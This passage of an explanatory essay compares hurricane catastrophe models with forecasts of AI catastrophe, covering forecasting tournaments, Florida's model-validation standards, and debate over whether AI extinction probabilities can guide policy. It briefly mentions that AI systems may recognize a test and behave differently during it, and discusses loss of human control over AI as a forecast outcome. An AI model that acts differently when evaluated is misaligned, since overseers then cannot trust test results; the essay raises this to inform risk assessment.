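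Breaking a total down can show where a disagreement lies. For high-risk flood zones, the national figure from First Street, a company that supplies flood ratings to property websites, is 1.5 times the average of the federal program's models. However, First Street's figure is higher in only 17 of the 48 contiguous states, and a few of those, such as Florida and South Carolina, account for the national gap. The share of properties that flood in First Street's model is also 1.38 times the share in the claims record, so at least part of the disagreement is about how often floods happen.

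Models can also produce similar totals but disagree about particular places. The public model and Aon's are fairly close for Florida as a whole, but across ZIP codes the variation in one model's estimates accounts for less than half of the variation in the other's. In some ZIP codes, one model gives a loss of almost nothing and another gives almost $100 per $1,000 of coverage. These differences would matter to a homeowner, though perhaps not to an insurer with customers all over the state.

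### Spread within a model and between models

Weinkle and Pielke (2017) compared five hurricane models in *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models* and found figures from $33 billion to $192 billion for Florida's 100-year loss. According to Dusseau and colleagues, this often-quoted range covers the models' 95 percent confidence bands rather than their best estimates. It therefore mixes each vendor's uncertainty about its own figure with the disagreement between vendors.

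A standard formula separates the two:

Total variance = average variance within the models + variance of the models' means

Suppose three models give an average annual loss of $2 million, $4 million and $9 million, and each vendor states a standard deviation of $1.5 million for its estimate. The variance within each model is 1.5², or 2.25. The three means average 5, and their squared distances from 5 are 9, 1 and 16, so the variance between models is 26 ÷ 3, or 8.67. The total variance is 10.92, and differences between the models account for 79 percent of it.

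An insurer that licenses only the first model sees an estimate of $2 million, give or take $1.5 million, and doesn't learn that another vendor's estimate is $9 million. Even if further research let all three vendors eliminate the uncertainty in their own estimates without changing their means, the overall standard deviation would fall only from $3.3 million to $2.9 million.

The formula works only if the standard deviations describe uncertainty about the estimate. The standard deviations in TWIA's tables, $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion, describe how much losses vary from year to year, since most years have low losses and a few have very high ones. Using them in the formula would attribute only 0.2 percent of the variance to differences between the models, which would make the models appear to agree almost perfectly.

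Dusseau and colleagues seem to make a similar mistake when they report that the flood program's average claims are well within one standard deviation of the average losses from two of the models. Those average losses are about $3 billion and $3.5 billion, and the standard deviations are over $5 billion, so average claims of zero would also be within one standard deviation.

### Making AI forecasts comparable

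Forecasts of AI catastrophe use different definitions of catastrophe, time frames and conditions. Even small changes in wording can produce inconsistent answers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent. They asked another group how likely human inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome. That group's median answer was 10 percent, although the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one.

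Imagine three forecasters, A, B and C, whose figures are 20 percent, 4 percent and 0.4 percent. A's figure is the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control by 2100 if AI surpasses humans at nearly everything by 2050. B and C estimate the chance of extinction by 2100, with no conditions. Comparing the three requires two more estimates from A, who puts the chance of AI surpassing humans by 2050 at 50 percent and thinks 40 percent of the catastrophes would be extinctions. A's comparable figure is 20% × 50% × 40%, or 4 percent, plus a little for AI that surpasses humans later. A therefore roughly agrees with B, and both disagree with C by a factor of about 10.

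Estimates that cover different dates are harder to convert. If the yearly risk were constant from the end of 2026, a 5 percent chance by 2050 would mean about 15 percent by 2100. But there is little reason to expect the yearly risk from such a fast-changing technology to stay constant, so it is better to ask everyone about the same dates.

Once forecasters are answering the same question, they can look for the cause of a disagreement, as Florida's forms allow. B and C could each split their figure into the chance that developers lose control and the chance that extinction follows if they do. If they differ only on the second chance, more evidence about how easily developers lose control won't resolve their disagreement.

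### The 2022 tournament and what came after

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament fixed its definitions and dates in advance. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. Of the 169 participants, 89 were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, mostly about world affairs. The other 80 were mainly experts on particular risks.

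| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

Months of discussion in teams hardly brought the groups closer. Since everyone had answered the same questions, differing definitions could not explain the gap.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) studied why estimates differ by bringing together 22 people who were either concerned or skeptical about the risk. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent. The participants searched for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. Resolving one of the best cruxes they found would be expected to narrow the roughly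 20-point gap by about 1 percentage point.

The study found moderate evidence that the groups disagreed because they had different long-term expectations and different general views of the world. It found moderate evidence against two other explanations, that the groups had misunderstood each other and that they expected different things in the next few years. Asked how likely AI was to cause severe harm over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a median of 30 percent and the concerned group 40 percent. That question also covered a wider range of harms, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that much of the disagreement was about how soon things could go wrong.

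The variance formula needs as much care here as with hurricanes. If a catastrophe counts as 1 and no catastrophe as 0, a forecast of 20 percent has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. This variance describes the randomness of the event, not the forecaster's uncertainty about the 20 percent. If the formula used variances of this kind, the difference between the concerned and the skeptics would account for only 11 percent of the total variance, even though their forecasts differ by a factor of more than 160. For a meaningful comparison, each forecaster would need to say how much their probability might change if they learned more.

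By 2025 some of the tournament's shorter-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had done so by more. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 percent and the experts 8.6 percent. Forecasts of scores on three AI benchmarks showed the same pattern:

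| Benchmark | Superforecasters' probability of the actual result | Experts' probability of the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The AI results are a reason, though not a strong one, to give the superforecasters' low risk figures less weight. Some superforecasters may have thought that dangerous systems were a long way off, but someone can be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right that people will keep it under control. The benchmarks also have little bearing on the disagreement about risk, which Rosenberg and colleagues found is mostly about what happens after 2030.

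### Why agreement is weak evidence

Both groups in the tournament thought AI was very unlikely to win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and both were wrong. They had seen the same record of AI progress up to 2022, so the second group's opinion added less evidence than it seemed to.

Hurricane modelers share much of their evidence too. In its 2023 submission, Moody's RMS changed the tracks of five hurricanes from 1961 to 1965, including Betsy and Cleo, because of a reanalysis of storms from those years. Every vendor that starts from the same federal database inherits these corrections and any remaining errors. If the database is missing some nineteenth-century storms, all the models may underestimate how often hurricanes occur, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

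Suppose each model's error has two parts, one that all the models share, with a standard deviation of 3, and one of its own, with a standard deviation of 1. The models' estimates will typically be within 1 or 2 of each other, but each will typically be off by about 3. A user who measures the uncertainty by the spread between the estimates will think they are about three times as precise as they are. Licensing more models of the same kind won't help, because the shared error doesn't affect the spread.

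AI forecasters may share even more, since they read many of the same papers, rely on the same benchmark results and, in a tournament, read one another's reasons. Their answers can therefore converge without any new evidence. In the cyberattack study by Murray and colleagues, a single language model played five security specialists, so close agreement among the five would show little except that the model is consistent.

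For the same reason, an estimate that differs from all the others may still be right. Karen Clark & Company's flood figure for Florida looks like a mistake mainly because four other models give much higher figures, and those models could share an error that the company's model avoids. To judge how strongly agreement supports an estimate, a user has to find out which data and assumptions the estimates share. Two forecasters who reach 5 percent from separate evidence, such as records of past accidents and experiments on current AI systems, give better support for that figure than ten who relied on the same report.

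## Testing an estimate when the events are rare

Since agreement between models proves little, people who rely on a model need another way to test it. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology revised its six statistical standards for hurricane models in 2025. Florida law calls for models that are "accurate or reliable" but defines neither word. The Commission treats a model as accurate if it meets the standards, and as reliable if repeated runs give statistically similar results with no known bias. A model could satisfy both definitions and still estimate the 100-year loss incorrectly.

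### Fitting the storm record

The first standard requires simulated storms to agree statistically with past ones. For each feature of a storm, vendors report the probability distribution they chose, the years of data they fitted it to and the years they checked it against. If they used the same years for both, a good fit mainly shows that the vendor did the fitting properly.

The Commission's reference list has 75 hurricanes that made landfall in Florida over 125 years. Of those years, 74 had no landfalls, 31 had one, 16 had two and 4 had three. A modeler might describe these counts with a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for events that strike independently at a constant average rate. It predicts about 69, 41, 12 and 3 years, respectively. A chi-square test adds up the mismatches between the predicted and actual counts. If the Poisson distribution were correct, chance would produce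 a total mismatch at least this large about 11 percent of the time, so the distribution passes at the usual 5 percent threshold. But if the modeler puts all the years with two or more hurricanes in one group, the figure drops to 3.5 percent and the distribution fails.

According to the standards, a chi-square test may not be rigorous enough. The choice of distribution matters to an insurer because the Poisson distribution predicts 15 years with several hurricanes, but there were 20 such years.

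The test is much weaker for the strongest storms. Of the 75 hurricanes, 26 were Category 1 and only 3 were Category 5. At 95 percent confidence, these counts are compatible with a Category 1 hurricane every three to seven years and a Category 5 hurricane every 14 to 200 years. A model that assumes a Category 5 hurricane every 20 years and one that assumes it every 150 years would both pass.

### Varying all the inputs together

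The next two standards concern how the model's output depends on its inputs. Vendors have to vary all the inputs at once, because some have a larger effect together. Doubling a storm's width might double the loss, and a certain increase in wind speed might also double it, but both changes together could multiply it by five.

The Commission has designed an exercise for this. Imaginary hurricanes travel due west across southern Florida, over a grid with an identical $100,000 house at each of 682 points. The vendor runs 100 random combinations of inputs for each of three storm categories. A *sensitivity analysis* then measures how strongly each input affects the loss. An *uncertainty analysis* measures how much the variance of the losses would shrink if the modeler knew an input exactly. These are the main results of the second analysis in the Commission's own demonstration:

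| Input | Category 1 | Category 3 | Category 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the wind field | 37.6% | 12.1% | 1.7% |
| Distance from the center to the strongest winds | 16.9% | 43.7% | 88.7% |
| Conversion to winds at ground level | 15.0% | 15.7% | 12.8% |
| Central pressure | 14.2% | 5.3% | 2.8% |

A modeler who had studied only weak hurricanes would work hardest on the shape of the wind field, which hardly matters in a Category 5 storm. Estimates of AI risk could have the same problem, because the factors that determine the cost of ordinary cybercrime may not be the ones that determine whether an attack becomes a catastrophe.

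This kind of analysis covers only the model's inputs, over the ranges someone chose for them. If the modeler left something out, its share of the uncertainty will appear to be zero. The analysis also takes each storm as given, so it can't reveal a mistake about how often such storms occur.

### Simulated years and real losses

The fourth standard limits the simulation's sampling error. In every county, the standard error must be below 2.5 percent of the estimated average loss. With simple random sampling, the imaginary insurer with five storms in its catalog would need about 78,000 simulated years to meet this limit. Reviewers look especially closely at Nassau County, in the northeastern corner of the state, where hurricanes are rare and the estimate takes more simulated years to stabilize.

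This is the easiest standard to meet, since a vendor can always simulate more years. But more simulated years won't correct a mistake about how often a storm occurs. Likewise, the 100,000 draws in the ransomware model make the calculation from the experts' numbers very precise, but they can't correct errors in those numbers.

For the fifth standard, vendors run their models on real hurricanes and compare the results with insurance claims. The claims must come from more than two insurers, including Citizens Property Insurance Corporation, the state's insurer of last resort. The hurricanes on the 2025 list are Irma (2017), Michael (2018) and Ian (2022), plus Helene and Milton (both 2024) if the data are available. Vendors must use the winds their own model generates, so the comparison tests the model's wind estimates as well as its damage estimates. They also break the results down by factors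 such as construction type, which can reveal that a model overestimates losses for wooden houses and underestimates them for masonry ones.

This comparison is the closest thing to a real test but, like AIR's estimate for Hurricane Andrew, it can't show whether the model has the right frequencies. Vendors may also have used the same claims to set their damage ratios, in which case only a new storm would be a fresh test. Thousands of claims from five storms are closer to five data points than to thousands, because one mistake about a storm's winds affects every claim from it. Suppose a model is typically off by 40 percent for a single storm. Its average error over five storms then has a standard error of 18 percent, so a consistent bias of 30 percent could be mistaken for chance. Only Michael was a Category 5 hurricane at landfall, and it struck a thinly populated part of the Panhandle, so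 none of the five shows what such a storm would do to Miami.

For the last standard, the vendor calculates the average yearly loss if the historical hurricanes struck today's homes and compares it with the average from the simulated catalog. The difference must be reasonable "given the body of data". If the standard deviation of yearly losses is three times their mean, the average of 125 years is uncertain by about 53 percent in either direction, so a model whose average was 40 percent too low could pass. With only 30 years of data, the margin would be over 100 percent, so this test is easiest to pass where people know least about the risk. Vendors also base their catalogs on the same historical storms, so part of the agreement comes from using the same data.

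### How little a clean record proves

For AI catastrophes there are no past events to compare with, only years in which none happened. If the yearly probability is *p*, the chance of *n* years without an event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest yearly probability that is still compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Years without an event | Highest compatible yearly probability |
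|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row roughly covers the time since the release of ChatGPT. Four years without a catastrophe can't rule out a yearly risk of 53 percent, but that doesn't make such a high risk likely. Those years also don't help much in choosing between more plausible figures. Suppose someone thinks that yearly risks of 0.1 percent and 5 percent are equally likely to be right. They should give the lower figure a probability of 55 percent after four years without a catastrophe, and 82 percent after thirty.

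Even this is too generous, because the formula assumes that the yearly probability stays the same. The AI systems of 2023 could do much less than those of 2026, so the absence of a catastrophe in 2023 is weak evidence about the risk in 2027. The record will never include human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

A clean record is stronger evidence when trials are short and plentiful. If an AI system completes 3,000 test runs without a certain failure, the failure rate in runs of that kind is probably below 1 in 1,000. But an airline would need three billion flight hours without a certain aircraft failure to show that it happens less than once in a billion hours. Engineers instead estimate how often each part fails and calculate the failure rate of the whole, for example with a diagram called a fault tree. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet,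 Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing the same for AI.

### Model-land

In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) describe model-land as an imaginary place where people judge models against other models and treat an event's frequency in a simulation as its real-world probability. Florida's simulation-error test takes place entirely in model-land, as does most of the sensitivity analysis.

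They worry most about what they call a Big Surprise, an important event that the model cannot produce. Many central banks used economic models with no financial sector, and those models may have been unable to produce the banking collapse of 2007 and 2008. After a Big Surprise, the modeler can't simply update the old probabilities, because they depended on an assumption that has turned out to be false.

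Thompson and Smith also argue that even slight errors in the equations for a chaotic system will make its long-range probability forecasts wildly wrong. This matters less for a hurricane catalog, which isn't meant to track the atmosphere over decades. But their warning about unmodeled events applies to both hurricanes and AI.

They see two ways out of model-land, depending on the task. In a "weather-like" task, the same model makes many forecasts that soon prove right or wrong. A weather model that makes a forecast every six hours will make about 7,300 in five years, enough to learn when to trust it. In a "climate-like" task, there may be only one forecast, or the outcome may not be known until long after the model is obsolete. The physicists who calculated whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere had no earlier cases to check their method against.

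For climate-like tasks, Thompson and Smith recommend that experts state how far they trust the model. Their example is the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Climate models produced a 90 percent interval for global temperature in 2100, but the report gave the real temperature only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. That raised the chance of a result outside the interval from 10 percent to about 33 percent. Nobody can test the two-thirds figure either, but readers can see it and dispute it.

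A correction of this kind matters most when the model's estimate is very low. Suppose a model puts the yearly chance of a disaster at one in a million. If there is a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong and the true figure is one in a thousand, the overall chance is about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

WTW, an insurance broker, applies the model-land warning to catastrophe models. It describes an insurer that suffers an extremely rare loss the year after adopting a model and has to decide whether it was unlucky or the model was wrong. Suppose the model gave the loss a return period of 200 years, and a rival model gave it 20. An insurer that was 90 percent sure of the first model should now be 47 percent sure, while one that was 99 percent sure should still be 91 percent sure. The conclusion depends heavily on how much the insurer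 trusted the model beforehand. WTW argues that a good fit to past data justifies that trust only if no other plausible model fits equally well and there is a strong reason to expect the future to resemble the past.

### The parts of an AI estimate that researchers can test now

Thompson and Smith's distinction also helps to sort the parts of an AI risk estimate. Some are weather-like, even though the whole is not.

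| Part of the estimate | Possible test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of common incidents, such as AI-assisted fraud | Forecast next year's number, then count | Unreported incidents and rare, very large ones |
| How much AI helps someone carry out a task | Compare people with and without it | Real attackers and newer systems |
| Forecasts for the next year or two | Score them when the answers are known | Skill at forecasting 2100 |
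| Chance that a dangerous ability leads to catastrophe | None | Everything |
| Disasters nobody has imagined | None | Everything |

Incident counts are the easiest to check, but they can be misleading about catastrophes. Carpenter and colleagues warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen. They also discuss a 2024 study by the research organization RAND, in which teams posing as terrorists planned a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. The study tested one part of a risk estimate, but its result applied to the models of the time, and AI has improved a lot since.

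Laboratory results are also hard to convert into a probability of harm, as the cyberattack models showed. Touzet and colleagues leave a validated method for this conversion to future research. Unlike storms, AI systems may recognize a test and behave differently during it.

Short-term forecasts would be especially valuable if their accuracy showed whose long-term forecasts to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) summarizes some evidence from the 2022 tournament on existential risk. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The correlations between participants' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero.

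Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple rule of predicting no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who always predicts no catastrophe will be right until one happens. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. Those results could be more informative, but they still won't show what will happen by 2100.

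Testing the easy parts of an estimate does not make the whole estimate accurate. Suppose researchers know the chance that criminals will obtain some dangerous ability to within a factor of 1.5, but the chance that this leads to catastrophe could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1 percent. The product of the two is uncertain by a factor of more than 100, and measuring the first number better would barely reduce that uncertainty. Researchers should therefore state which numbers in an estimate have been tested.

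### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They accept such forecasts as research and as a possible help to companies. Their first premise is that a government owes a justification to the people it restricts, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, and that a probability alone is not a justification. The forecaster therefore has to explain where the number comes from, and the essay considers past cases, theory and personal judgment as possible sources.

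An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident well by looking at thousands of similar drivers. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from AI by comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons shows how likely it is that someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This is their strongest premise, because the comparisons may suggest what could go wrong but can't provide a frequency.

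Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. Hurricane modelers also extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, where the outcome depends on technical progress and what governments do.

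The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower. Their written reasons relied mostly on speculation rather than quantitative models.

The next premise is that a good track record can't show that these judgments are reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. The first reports it, and the second does the same but never gives a figure below 1 percent. They calculate that showing the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating the probability of rare events.

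That conclusion is too strong. The calculation has the two forecasters predict different events, so differences in luck hide the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough under either rule. The two forecasters give identical answers except on the roughly 1,000 questions where the true probability is below 1 percent, so a tester could ask only about unlikely events. If a forecaster gives 1 percent to each of 300 independent events and none happens, the forecaster has probably overestimated. But success with 300 unlikely events in politics or business would not prove skill at forecasting extinction from AI, so this premise depends on the lack of comparable cases.

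Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a summary of the tournament's results, reports that participants who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for biological and nuclear risks. That suggests a general outlook influenced their answers, but such an outlook could make a figure too low as easily as too high. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons the figures might be too low, arguing that people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof.

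Another of their reasons is that some scoring rules severely penalize a forecaster for giving a very low probability to something that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster will choose a figure near the top of the range. This is less convincing, because a forecaster who considers 0.01 percent and 1 percent equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5 percent, which is also the right figure for weighing costs and benefits.

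Finally, errors in the estimate matter more when the potential loss is so large. If eight billion people could die, a 1 percent risk means 80 million expected deaths and a 0.01 percent risk means 800,000. A government could justify far more drastic measures with the first figure than with the second, but nobody can show which is closer to the truth.

### Replies to the argument

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) answers that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but in vaguer terms. Narayanan and Kapoor's description of a risk as "negligible" is as open to interpretation as a developer's rating of "low". Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, adds that stating a number makes clear what evidence would change someone's mind.

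One of Hickman's examples inadvertently shows another advantage. A skeptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. The skeptic also sees a 1 percent chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the skeptic's total. If the skeptic had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worrying", nobody could have found the mistake. Forecasters can check estimates for consistency now, without waiting for a catastrophe.

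A reader commenting below Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objects that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. The essay says that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but it is hard to see how anyone could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The principle that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions doesn't help, because it is a view about government, not evidence about AI. Someone who thinks that a government must also justify leaving people exposed to danger would divide the burden differently.

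Another comment points out that forecasts of extinction usually include a guess about what people will do to prevent it. If a forecaster says 1 percent because they expect strict regulation, a government that cites the 1 percent as a reason not to regulate removes the basis for the number. For the forecasts to be useful for policy, forecasters would have to give separate figures with and without the regulation. Hurricane modelers don't have this problem, because insurance prices don't affect where hurricanes go.

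### The uses that survive

The objections and replies rule out some uses of an AI risk estimate, but numbers are still useful for stating a disagreement clearly, finding contradictions, deciding what to measure next and showing how opinion changes. Hickman recalls that the Metaculus community put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and 70 percent on February 11, 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. That question had an answer within months, whereas a rising estimate of extinction risk would show that forecasters had become more worried, but not that their worry was justified.

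An estimate can also guide a decision if the best choice is the same across the whole plausible range. For example, a catastrophe might cost $10 trillion, with estimates of its yearly probability ranging from 0.01 to 1 percent. The table shows the probability at which each of three hypothetical measures would pay for itself.

| Yearly cost of the measure | Reduction in the risk | Break-even yearly probability | Worthwhile? |
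|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | One tenth | 0.005% | Yes, across the whole range |
| $1 billion | One tenth | 0.1% | Depends on the estimate |
| $500 billion | One half | 10% | No, across the whole range |

The range is enough to decide about the cheapest and most expensive measures, but not about the one in the middle. Picking a single figure from the range to decide that case, whether a high one to support the measure or a low one to oppose it, assumes precision that the estimate doesn't have. The result also depends on the assumed loss of $10 trillion. Somebody who thinks extinction would be vastly worse than that would accept much more expensive measures, and testing the probability can't settle that disagreement.

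Hurricane insurers often have to rely on a single figure, because they must set a price for any policy they offer, even if the 100-year loss behind it is uncertain by half. A government dealing with AI has more choice. It can start with measures that make sense at any plausible level of risk, and fund research that might narrow the range of estimates before it decides on other measures. But waiting could do harm if the risk turns out to be near the top of the range.

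## Reviewing a proprietary model in Florida

A Florida insurer must estimate the hurricane losses in its prices with a model that the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology has accepted. Under the current rules, a vendor must meet 38 standards, only six of which are statistical. Reviewers also read source code, question the vendor's scientists for several days and study trade secrets. Verisk's latest model went through this process in 2024 and 2025, under the previous standards.

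### The written submission

Verisk filed its submission on October 29, 2024. A submission has to explain how the model meets each standard, not just repeat the standard's wording. Experts in fields such as meteorology and engineering sign forms certifying that the model complies and that nobody has influenced their opinion. These experts may be the vendor's own employees, so a signature mainly shows who is responsible if the statement is wrong.

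The Commission then sorts its objections into two kinds. A "deficiency" is missing or unclear documentation, and the vendor must correct it in writing by a deadline or the review ends. An "issue" is a question about how the model works or whether its theory is sound, and the vendor can answer it in person. If the Commission wants extra public documents about an issue, it must ask every vendor for them, so that no vendor has to reveal more than its competitors.

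The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Professional Team Report* (2025) on Verisk lists three deficiencies that the Commission found in the company's submission in January 2025. Verisk had left out its analyses of Hurricanes Irma and Michael, half of an answer about vulnerability, and the number of damage functions in the model. The first omission was the most serious, because those analyses compare the model with real losses. Verisk supplied all the missing material on time.

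### The inspection

The Professional Team is a group of outside experts who inspect models for the Commission, usually at the vendor's premises. It sends each vendor a letter of questions in advance. During the visit, it has the vendor run the model while the team watches, so that nobody can recalibrate it to produce the desired results.

Five team members and an observer began their review of Verisk on March 24, 2025. Verisk's side had 48 people, including three outside experts who had reviewed the model for the company. Much of the discussion was about why the new version gave different losses from the old one. These were some of the questions:

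| The team's question | Verisk's answer |
|---|---|
| Why had new storm data changed losses by up to 25 percent in several counties? | Hurricanes Ian and Nicole (both 2022) had raised the frequency and intensity of landfalls. |
| Why had an earlier increase in the western Panhandle reversed? | The old version had added Hurricane Sally (2020). The new one added two seasons with no landfalls there. |
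| Why had losses changed in the neighboring Gulf and Franklin Counties? | The points that represent ZIP Codes had moved inland in Gulf County and toward the coast in Franklin County. |
| How could the model take account of sea temperatures? | This version makes no climate adjustments. |

These answers explain the changes, but they also show how sensitive the model is to new data. Adding two seasons to more than a century of records changed some counties' loss estimates by as much as a quarter. In its published comments, the team doesn't address whether two seasons should have that much influence.

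Verisk also told the team about the four forms it had based on the wrong historical storms. It had sent corrected versions four days before the visit, and the model itself had not changed.

The hardest question concerned the order of the steps in calculating winds at the surface. Suppose a storm has winds of 120 mph well above the ground, moves forward at 15 mph and loses a fifth of its wind speed to friction near the surface. If a model adds the forward speed first and then applies the friction, it gets 108 mph. In the opposite order, it gets 111 mph. (This example is invented, because Verisk's actual method is a trade secret.)

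The team looked at the source code and found that the order of the steps matched Verisk's documents. This confirmed that the code did what Verisk intended, but not that Verisk's method was right. The team had not reached a consensus by the scheduled end of the visit and attributed this to travel schedules, so the Commission's chair allowed an extra day. After a video meeting on April 3, the team asked Verisk to explain its wind calculation to the Commission in closed session.

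### Why the team may not suggest a fix

If the team finds that a model breaks a standard, it may comment on the vendor's proposed correction but "shall not tell the modeling organization how to correct" the fault. The vendor can correct the fault during the visit or ask for a second inspection. If the vendor disagrees with the team, it can argue its case before the Commission or withdraw.

The rules give no reason for this ban, but there are good ones. If the team designed a correction, it would later have to judge its own work. Its members also know the secrets of competing companies. The team's leader, the statistician Mark Johnson, inspected the models of Moody's, Verisk and Impact Forecasting within eight weeks, and his advice to one could easily have drawn on what another had shown him. If several vendors adopted the same correction, their models would also share any mistake in it, and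 agreement between them would be weaker evidence that they were right.

The drawback is that a vendor may waste time on corrections that the team won't accept. The vendor probably knows its own model best, though, and this way it remains responsible for the result.

### Trade secrets

Florida law generally requires public bodies to meet in public. Vendors would not reveal their trade secrets at the Commission's meetings because competitors were in the audience. The Professional Team could see the secrets at the vendor's premises but had to keep them from the Commission's members, who therefore had to take the team's word for part of what they were voting on. In 2005, the legislature allowed the Commission to discuss trade secrets in closed meetings.

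In a closed session, everyone except the vendor gives up their phones and laptops unless they are needed for the meeting. The vendor hands out 18 numbered copies of its presentation and collects them before anyone leaves the room. Florida law requires a recording of the whole session but exempts the recording from disclosure. Members may not vote during the session.

Anyone can read the final submission of an accepted model on the Commission's website. The Professional Team's report is also public, but the vendor may first remove anything it considers a trade secret. If the team disagrees that a passage is secret, staff seal it in an envelope, which they open for the Commission at the closed session.

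Under the 2025 standards, vendors may keep four of the forms secret. One compares the model's results with claims paid by Citizens, the state's insurer of last resort. Another form with claims comparisons is public, but outsiders may not see how well a model matches the losses of one of the state's most important insurers. Even in the closed session, vendors don't show the Commission's members anything that contracts with other companies forbid them to show.

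### The vote

After the closed session, the vendor explains in public how its model meets each standard, and the Professional Team comments. The Commission's members then vote by roll call on each of the six groups of standards. Any member can ask for a separate vote on a single standard, and members who are present may abstain only if they have a direct conflict of interest. A model must meet every standard to be accepted. The vendor has 30 days to appeal, but the same Commission hears the appeal. If the appeal fails, the vendor must wait until the Commission next revises its standards, which it does every two years.

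These are the six groups, with the number of standards that each contained after the 2025 revision:

| Group | Standards | Examples of what they cover |
|---|---|---|
| General | 4 | Staff qualifications, use of AI, editing |
| Meteorological | 6 | Storm records, wind fields, weakening over land |
| Statistical | 6 | Fit to past storms, sensitivity, comparison with claims |
| Vulnerability | 4 | Damage to buildings and contents, effect of stronger roofs |
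| Actuarial | 8 | Insured property, deductibles, probable maximum loss |
| Computer and information | 10 | Documentation, code, testing, security |

One of the Commission's actuarial standards requires each part of a model to be sound by itself, without making up for bias in another part. If a model's winds are too strong and its damage ratios are too low by just enough to match past claims, the total will look right until builders start using stronger roofs or a different kind of storm arrives. In its 2025 reports on Moody's and Impact Forecasting, the team wrote that it had seen no evidence of deliberate adjustments of this kind. Accidental ones would be harder to find, because a vendor that tunes its damage ratios to claims may correct for faulty winds without knowing it.

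### The new standards on AI

During the 2025 inspections, the Commission had the team ask the vendors Verisk, Moody's and Impact Forecasting about their use of AI. The team also asked Florida International University, as the Commission noted in its report on the university's public model (Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, 2025). That October, the Commission adopted two standards on the subject.

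The first covers AI in the hurricane model itself, for example in its wind or damage calculations. The vendor must have a written policy and must document which kinds of AI it uses, what it uses them for, how it trained them and how it measures their performance. The second covers AI used to write or test the software. The vendor must set out which uses it allows and prohibits, how it checks the output, who is responsible and how staff report malfunctions. It must also train its staff and review the policy regularly.

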